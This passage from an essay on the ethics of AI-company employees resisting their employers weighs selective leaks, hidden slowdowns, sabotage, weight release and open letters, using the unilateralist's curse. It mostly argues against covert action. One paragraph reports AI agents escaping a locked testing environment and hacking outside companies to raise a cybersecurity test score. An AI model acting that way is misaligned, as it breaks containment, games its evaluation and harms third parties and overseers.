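An AI company can give good reasons for keeping its test reports confidential. The reports may reveal trade secrets that rivals would copy, or describe weaknesses in the company's security. A report on biological weapons may also quote the model's answers, so publishing it could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Transformer adds that executives fear a company will become unmanageable if staff can release anything they like and call it whistleblowing.

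An employee can meet most of these concerns by choosing carefully what to disclose. To understand what the company did, the public needs to know which model failed, what kind of danger the test measured, how serious the failure was, and that a manager ordered staff to hide it. The public does not need the testers' questions or the model's answers. Similarly, SB 53 lets a company remove details from its published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but requires the company to describe what kind of material it removed and why. If the company could have published the result without the dangerous details, the employee can probably do the same.

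The directive also gives her a legal reason to be selective. It protects people who disclose trade secrets only if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, and it does not excuse any crime they committed to get the information.

Companies and governments sometimes object that any disclosure will help a hostile state. Saunders thinks this concern should not be "a trump card applicable in every circumstance", and that those who raise it should at least describe a specific threat based on current intelligence. He was discussing how widely companies should consult before taking risks, but his point seems to apply to leaks too. A hostile state could learn a great deal from the model's code, but much less from a one-sentence report that it failed a test.

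Disclosing only selected material still carries risks. Because the model is already on sale, a malicious person could learn which product to try from even the bare statement that it helps with biological weapons. That is a strong reason to tell the company or a regulator first, so that someone can restrict the model before the news spreads. If the employee removes all the technical detail, readers also have little way of knowing whether the test was a good one. And the employee may not be qualified to decide which details are dangerous, especially if she works in another department.

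### Choosing whom to tell

These problems are smallest if she goes to a regulator. She can hand over more of the report because officials need the details to judge the test. The directive also forbids European authorities to use trade secrets for anything beyond proper follow-up. She should still leave out unrelated secrets, as well as dangerous material that the officials don't need or can't store safely. In the example, going to a regulator is lawful and likely to be effective, so she should clearly start there.

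A journalist would be a reasonable second choice if the regulator ignored her, or if she had good evidence it would. She might be breaking the law in California by doing this, but Delmas's conditions seem to support her if she hands over only what shows the failed test and the order to hide it. The journalist can ask the company whether it fixed the fault, consult an expert, and remove anything she missed. Handing over the full report is harder to justify because it would give dangerous material to people who may not know how to protect it. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, says they usually approach the media only after raising their concerns informally and then through an official channel. If so, most of them already do roughly what Delmas asks.

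Posting the documents online removes these safeguards. Nobody checks the documents first, the company has no chance to restrict the model, and she cannot take them back. Posting the full report would be very hard to defend, because a journalist could give the public nearly all of the benefit without publishing the dangerous answers. Posting two carefully edited pages might satisfy all three conditions if the danger were immediate, the regulator had failed to act and no journalist would look at them. Posting them would probably do less harm than giving a journalist the whole folder.

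The order of her choices could change if the company had hidden the result without breaking any law. Suppose the test concerned cyberattacks, the company said nothing about it, and she is a contractor. She can still tell the Attorney General, but he may have no power to act, and the law may not protect her from losing her contract. This gives her a better reason to go to a journalist early, if the danger is serious enough that the public needs to know. But her complaint against the company is also weaker, because legislators left it free to keep the result secret.

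## Hidden slowdowns and sabotage at an AI company

Leaking is little use to an employee who objects to something her company has already announced. Some OpenAI staff were in this position at the end of February 2026, when the company agreed to supply AI to the US military. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms because it wanted limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI claimed its contract protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in it.

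Within about a week, around the start of March, *OpenAI employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged OpenAI's staff to stop doing good work. Forum members then argued at length about whether this would be right. The thread is a rare debate about a hidden slowdown that someone had actually proposed.

### The argument for staying and working badly

*OpenAI employees* argues that the contract requires human oversight of weapons only where the law does, and that the government can declare almost anything lawful. Many people had cancelled their subscriptions in protest, but the author thought this would hardly hurt a company that gets most of its money from investors. Other posts had said that staff had a moral duty to resign, but the author asked them only to stop doing good work. Anyone who lost their job over it, the author added, could easily find another during the AI boom.

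The argument does not explain how bad work would change the contract. Executives who noticed that a product was late would have no reason to connect the delay with the military. The author, who claims to specialize in engineering, not rhetoric, later admitted writing the post quickly and offered to replace it with a better one, but stood by its overall point.

Many of the replies were about honesty. One commenter argued that every contract has an unwritten clause in which each side promises that it is not secretly trying to harm the other. Another replied that employees agree to do certain work for pay, not to serve the chief executive's aims, and that people write contracts so they don't have to rely on unspoken expectations. The second commenter is right that an employee need not share her boss's goals. But this commenter also said that one reason to work hard was having told a manager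 that a project would be finished that week. An employee who says this while planning not to finish is breaking an explicit promise, whether or not the contract has an unwritten clause.

Several people pointed out that staff could leave. The post had stressed how easily they could find other jobs to show that they risked little by working badly. Their job prospects also make it harder for them to claim that they had no alternative.

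The author replied that OpenAI's leaders had broken their side of the bargain first, since the company had begun as a philanthropic project to benefit humanity, then started seeking profit, and was now working for the military. Even one of the post's critics called this a legitimate point. The author compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. In this game, someone who keeps cooperating with a traitor keeps losing. Another commenter answered that if players sometimes betray each other by accident, each can feel that the other is always the betrayer.

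A more basic problem with secret retaliation is that executives who never discover a slowdown learn nothing from it. Retaliation works in the repeated game because the other player notices it and learns that betrayal brings punishment. Some of the harm also falls on colleagues, who may have broken no commitments. An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, likewise accused the company of violating its charter, but concluded that critics should put more pressure on it from outside, which seems a better response to a broken promise.

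One commenter had considered joining OpenAI to do a bad job there, but narrowly decided against it. They thought it much worse to join in good faith and turn on the company later, because everyone else who had trusted them would wonder whether they would be betrayed next. This objection applies to a disillusioned engineer who turns on the company, but not to Brennan's Ann, who joins a mafia to bring it down. The difference is probably smaller than the commenter thought, since an infiltrator deceives her colleagues from the first day.

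The most useful reply distinguished working to rule, which need not involve lying, from dishonest or destructive acts. The commenter thought working to rule was probably justified if the employer is evil, but found dishonest or destructive acts dubious in this case. An employee who stops volunteering for extra projects, and would admit it if her manager asked, deceives nobody. The commenters did not settle which kind of conduct the post recommended, because some of the post's advice amounted to skipping optional work and some involved pretence.

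### Testing a hidden slowdown

How the main theories apply to a slowdown has to be inferred. Brennan's theory covers only acts that stop a particular wrong, so it would not justify a slowdown meant to punish OpenAI or change its politics. Delmas and Lai allow wider aims, and on their theories a slowdown might serve justice by reducing an employee's contribution to an unjust project. But she could end her contribution by refusing the work or resigning, so this aim does not explain why she should stay and pretend to work at full speed.

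She therefore needs a stronger premise, that her bad work makes a harmful outcome less likely and does so better than anything she could do openly. There is little evidence for this. A large company can usually absorb one engineer's poor performance, and the few people it cannot replace would do better to threaten openly to leave. Alexander Turner, a research scientist who tried to stop Google from signing a similar military contract, thought the company would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explains that he thought ten stars who were ready to walk out, or perhaps just one, might change its mind. If he was right, the people whose slowdown would matter most also have the most influence when they openly threaten to leave.

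Many employees acting together could have more effect, but they would have to find one another, and a plan that hundreds of people know about will not stay hidden for long. One commenter predicted that without coordination, only some staff would stop doing good work, which would make the company's systems less safe without slowing the company down. This is plausible because the employees most likely to respond to a moral appeal may also be the most careful about safety.

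Another commenter said that deliberately doing bad alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, was one of the worst things an employee could do. That seems right, because a slowdown that damages work protecting the public harms the people it was meant to help. It also fails the test of proportionality to bystanders that Lai takes from McMahan. Doing less work is also easier to defend than doing bad work, since a late feature rarely injures anyone, but a faulty one may reach users who trust it.

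A slowdown could also help a less careful competitor. Some commenters feared that if OpenAI fell behind, Google DeepMind or Elon Musk's xAI would win the race to build superintelligent AI, and they considered both worse. One reply compared this to banning two of the three fastest runners from a race. The winner would probably take longer to finish, and the remaining leader, facing less competition, might also choose to slow down.

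The analogy assumes that the banned runners go home, but the post expected OpenAI's staff to find jobs elsewhere, and some of them would presumably speed up its rivals. The commenter who drew the analogy also believed that the leading companies' models were all about equally unsafe, so it hardly mattered who won. An employee who disagreed would have to compare her employer with its rivals, whose internal precautions she probably knows much less about. More than a thousand AI workers later argued in a public letter that no single company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. If that is true, a single engineer is even less likely to succeed.

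The slowdown does better on narrow proportionality. The company loses part of a salary and some output, which is a small harm if it really is doing something seriously wrong. But such a small harm to the company usually brings an equally small benefit to anyone else.

### Testing sabotage

Sabotage can have a much larger effect, because one person may be able to stop a particular system, at least for a while. It therefore suits Brennan's theory better than a slowdown does, but it also needs more to be true. Taking Brennan's conditions together with Lai's and Delmas's, a saboteur would need to establish roughly the following:

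1. The system threatens people with severe harm in the near future, and exposing them to it is an injustice, not just a policy she dislikes.
2. Damaging the system would prevent the harm or usefully delay it.
3. No open act, including disclosure, has a good chance of doing the same.
4. The damage would not endanger people who rely on the system, or make the system itself more dangerous.
5. The losses would fall mainly on people who are responsible for the wrong.

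The evidence for the first premise has become stronger. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, the sponsors of several American states' AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). These incidents show that AI systems can do serious harm their developers did not intend, but an employee would still need evidence that the particular system in front of her is about to kill people.

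The same incident weakens the third premise. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had forced the company to pause training. According to Axios, he also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. A critic may reasonably doubt that one pause was enough, but if executives stop work when they see evidence of danger, an employee has good reason to show them more of it. The legislators' statement also suggests that some elected officials would want to see such evidence.

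The fourth premise is probably the hardest to satisfy. The legislators worry that researchers cannot reliably prevent their models from "going rogue". If researchers who work openly, with tests and colleagues to catch their mistakes, cannot predict what a model will do, someone who tampers with it in secret is unlikely to do better. She might cause the accident she feared. Anyone who later investigated a failure could also mistake her damage for a flaw in the model and fix the wrong thing.

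The second premise is open to doubt because a company can often repair or rebuild what it has lost. A delay of a few weeks helps only if somebody uses the time. If a regulator is about to examine the system, the saboteur has to explain why she did not send the regulator her evidence instead. The fifth premise fails if the losses fall on customers, or on colleagues who reasonably believe the work is safe.

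A case could still meet all five. Suppose a tester sees a system fail badly the night before its release, her managers insist on releasing it anyway, no official can act in time, and she can delay the release by a day without affecting anyone who already uses the company's products. She might well be justified in doing so, much as a train passenger may be justified in pulling the emergency brake. But the passenger tells the driver why. If the tester hides what she did, her colleagues may assume that an ordinary fault caused the delay, fix it, and release the system a day late. The case therefore supports openly stopping the release more than it supports hidden sabotage.

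### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone at a company is well-meaning and honestly checks these five premises, some people may get the answer wrong, and one mistake can be enough to cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. If each member acts on her own judgment, the group will take harmful steps too often, even if nobody in it is selfish or biased. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

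In their model, an act has a true value that nobody knows. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and she acts if her estimate is above zero. When the act is in fact harmful, each person has some probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If there are *N* people and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose errors in estimating the act's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One person then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the act worthwhile, but the chance that at least one of four people does so is about 50%. The group's average estimate may be very accurate, but the person with the highest estimate determines whether the act happens.

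Suppose that sabotage at an AI company would be unjustified, that 200 employees are in a position to carry it out, and that each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging it justified. The probability that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, the probability is still about 18%. To bring it below 5%, each employee's chance of making the mistake would have to be less than about 1 in 3,900.

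These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how often employees misjudge whether sabotage is justified. They also assume independent errors, but colleagues who read the same forums and hear the same rumours tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is an even chance that a persuasive but mistaken argument for sabotage circulates among the staff. Each employee has a 2% chance of believing it if it circulates, and nobody is misled otherwise. Each employee's overall chance of error is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of them errs falls from 87% to about 49%. When the argument does circulate, however, an average of four employees believe it.

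Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can spoil something that everybody else supports, as a saboteur does. The curse is milder when people can undo the act, although they may still waste much effort reversing one another's work.

Their remedy is a *principle of conformity*, under which people in such situations become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to share information before deciding. Another is to correct for the curse privately. A person who finds herself the only one willing to act should treat this as evidence that her estimate is too high. In one version of the model, two people do best if each acts only when the perceived benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations, and for four people the threshold is one standard deviation. The third way is to keep one's own opinion but leave the decision to the group, by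 following existing laws, holding a vote, or at least imagining how a vote would go.

A secret saboteur can hardly discuss her plan or put it to a vote. She can imagine a vote among her colleagues, but nearly all of them are still doing their jobs, which suggests they would vote against her. She could object that her colleagues are a skewed sample, because people who thought the work too dangerous never applied or have already left. Bostrom and colleagues accept that an objection of this sort has some force, and that it may be fairer to count everyone the act affects. But if the saboteur appeals to what the wider public would want, she can't ask them without giving up the secrecy her plan depends on.

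A more troubling objection is that conforming would have kept Daniel Ellsberg quiet, since most people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well than ones that turned out badly, and that outsiders affected by the war might have voted for the leak. They also concede that where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may do some good by counteracting them. Employees of AI companies face such pressures, including large salaries, so the curse does not prove that there would be too much sabotage overall. But it does give an individual employee a strong reason to distrust a conclusion that hardly any of her informed colleagues share.

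A saboteur might also say that her company is the real unilateralist. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it is too risky, and the twentieth goes ahead. AI companies are in a similar position if the most optimistic of them sets the pace for everybody. This is a good criticism of the companies, though it is inferred from the paper, which does not discuss them. But the solution is for more people to share in the decision, and a saboteur who also acts alone may only start the kind of tug-of-war the paper warns about.

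### Disclosure, weight release and the chance to correct a mistake

Disclosure brings more people into the decision, and this makes it less vulnerable to the curse. If an employee wrongly believes that a test result shows a grave danger and sends it to a regulator, specialists there can read it and tell her that she has misunderstood. Her mistake has little effect unless they make it too. Suppose that outsiders catch nine out of ten mistaken disclosures. With 200 employees who each have a 1% chance of error, the probability that at least one mistaken disclosure succeeds is about 18%, not 87%. (This assumes that the outsiders' errors are independent as well.)

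Outsiders cannot check hidden sabotage because they do not know that it happened, let alone what the saboteur believed or what evidence she had. If she was wrong, she and the next employee tempted to do the same may never find out.

Some information does harm as soon as it is released, before anyone can assess it. A model's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's supervision. An employee who copied and released the weights of a dangerous model could not take them back, and safeguards that the company controls would no longer protect anyone. If she was protesting that the model could help terrorists, she would have made it available to them. Even a copy she kept to herself might be easier to steal than the original.

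Releasing the weights makes more sense if she objects to a few companies controlling a powerful technology, because release at least reduces their control. People disagree about whether companies should publish weights. In July 2026, supporters appealed to a long tradition of learning from and building on existing technologies, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though his company said it had never advocated a ban. An employee who released a model's weights on her own would permanently decide the matter for everyone, though only for that model.

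Bostrom and colleagues describe a close historical parallel. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether this did more harm than good. An employee who cannot predict the effects of releasing the weights any better has a strong reason not to release them, since she could protest against secrecy without doing so.

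### Open letters and an open resignation

Whether covert resistance is necessary depends partly on what open dissent can achieve. In the dispute that prompted the forum post, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a public letter urging limits on military AI. They said government officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." A hidden slowdown does not counter that strategy, because a worker who conceals her objection cannot encourage anyone else to object.

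Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, also spoke publicly, writing on the blog Windows on Theory in March 2026 that, if it were up to him, the company would focus on purely beneficial uses of AI such as science, healthcare and education.

A much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. On the first day it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By 2 August it had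 1,324 signatories, according to Willison.

Two years earlier, nobody still working at OpenAI had signed the Right to Warn letter by name. An employee who worries that AI is advancing too fast can now say so in public alongside her own chief executive, which makes it much harder for her to argue that she has to resist in secret.

However, the letter is weaker evidence than its number of signatures suggests. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that it asked for help building tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, not for a slowdown itself. Signing a statement that one's employer endorses is also a poor test of whether the employer tolerates criticism, and nearly a quarter of the first signatories still withheld their names. It is also unclear whether the staff changed their employers' minds, since OpenAI and Anthropic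 had already called for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*.

Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind is a better test, because he opposed something his employer wanted to do. It began in January 2026, after federal officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the officers' department. He emailed three of Google's chief executives under his own name and got no reply. In February, he called on colleagues in an internal discussion channel to stand with Anthropic against pressure from the Pentagon, and more than 125 of them reacted to his message with a heart.

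Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for a contract with real limits and oversight. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff, but as far as Turner could tell, they did nothing with it. He also sought help at a conference in Paris, where the leaders of an association for safe and ethical AI promised to poll their members on a statement supporting Anthropic. By his account, they never did. Around the end of April, news broke that Google had signed a deal without restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He resigned and published his story.

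This account is Turner's alone, and he warns that readers cannot verify what he says about private conversations. If it is broadly accurate, he campaigned openly for months without losing his job. He persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to co-sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. He thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant about the deal, but he did not stop it. Dean later left to start a company, though Turner knows of no public evidence that the deal was the reason.

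The failure of open methods would not by itself make covert ones necessary, because the covert ones would also have to work where the open ones had not. Turner comes closer than anyone else here to having exhausted the alternatives, and his managers seem to have ignored his proposal rather than considered and rejected it. But the contract gave the military access to AI that Google already had, so he could not have prevented that access by secretly doing worse research. Sabotaging the systems after the military began to use them might have endangered soldiers and civilians who had no part in the decision. Resigning ended his own contribution and left him free to tell the public what had happened.

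Few employees have his access to senior people, and some would lose too much by resigning. An engineer whose visa depends on her job, for example, has a better excuse for staying and for doing no more than her contract requires. But her difficulties do not make a hidden slowdown or sabotage any more likely to protect the public.
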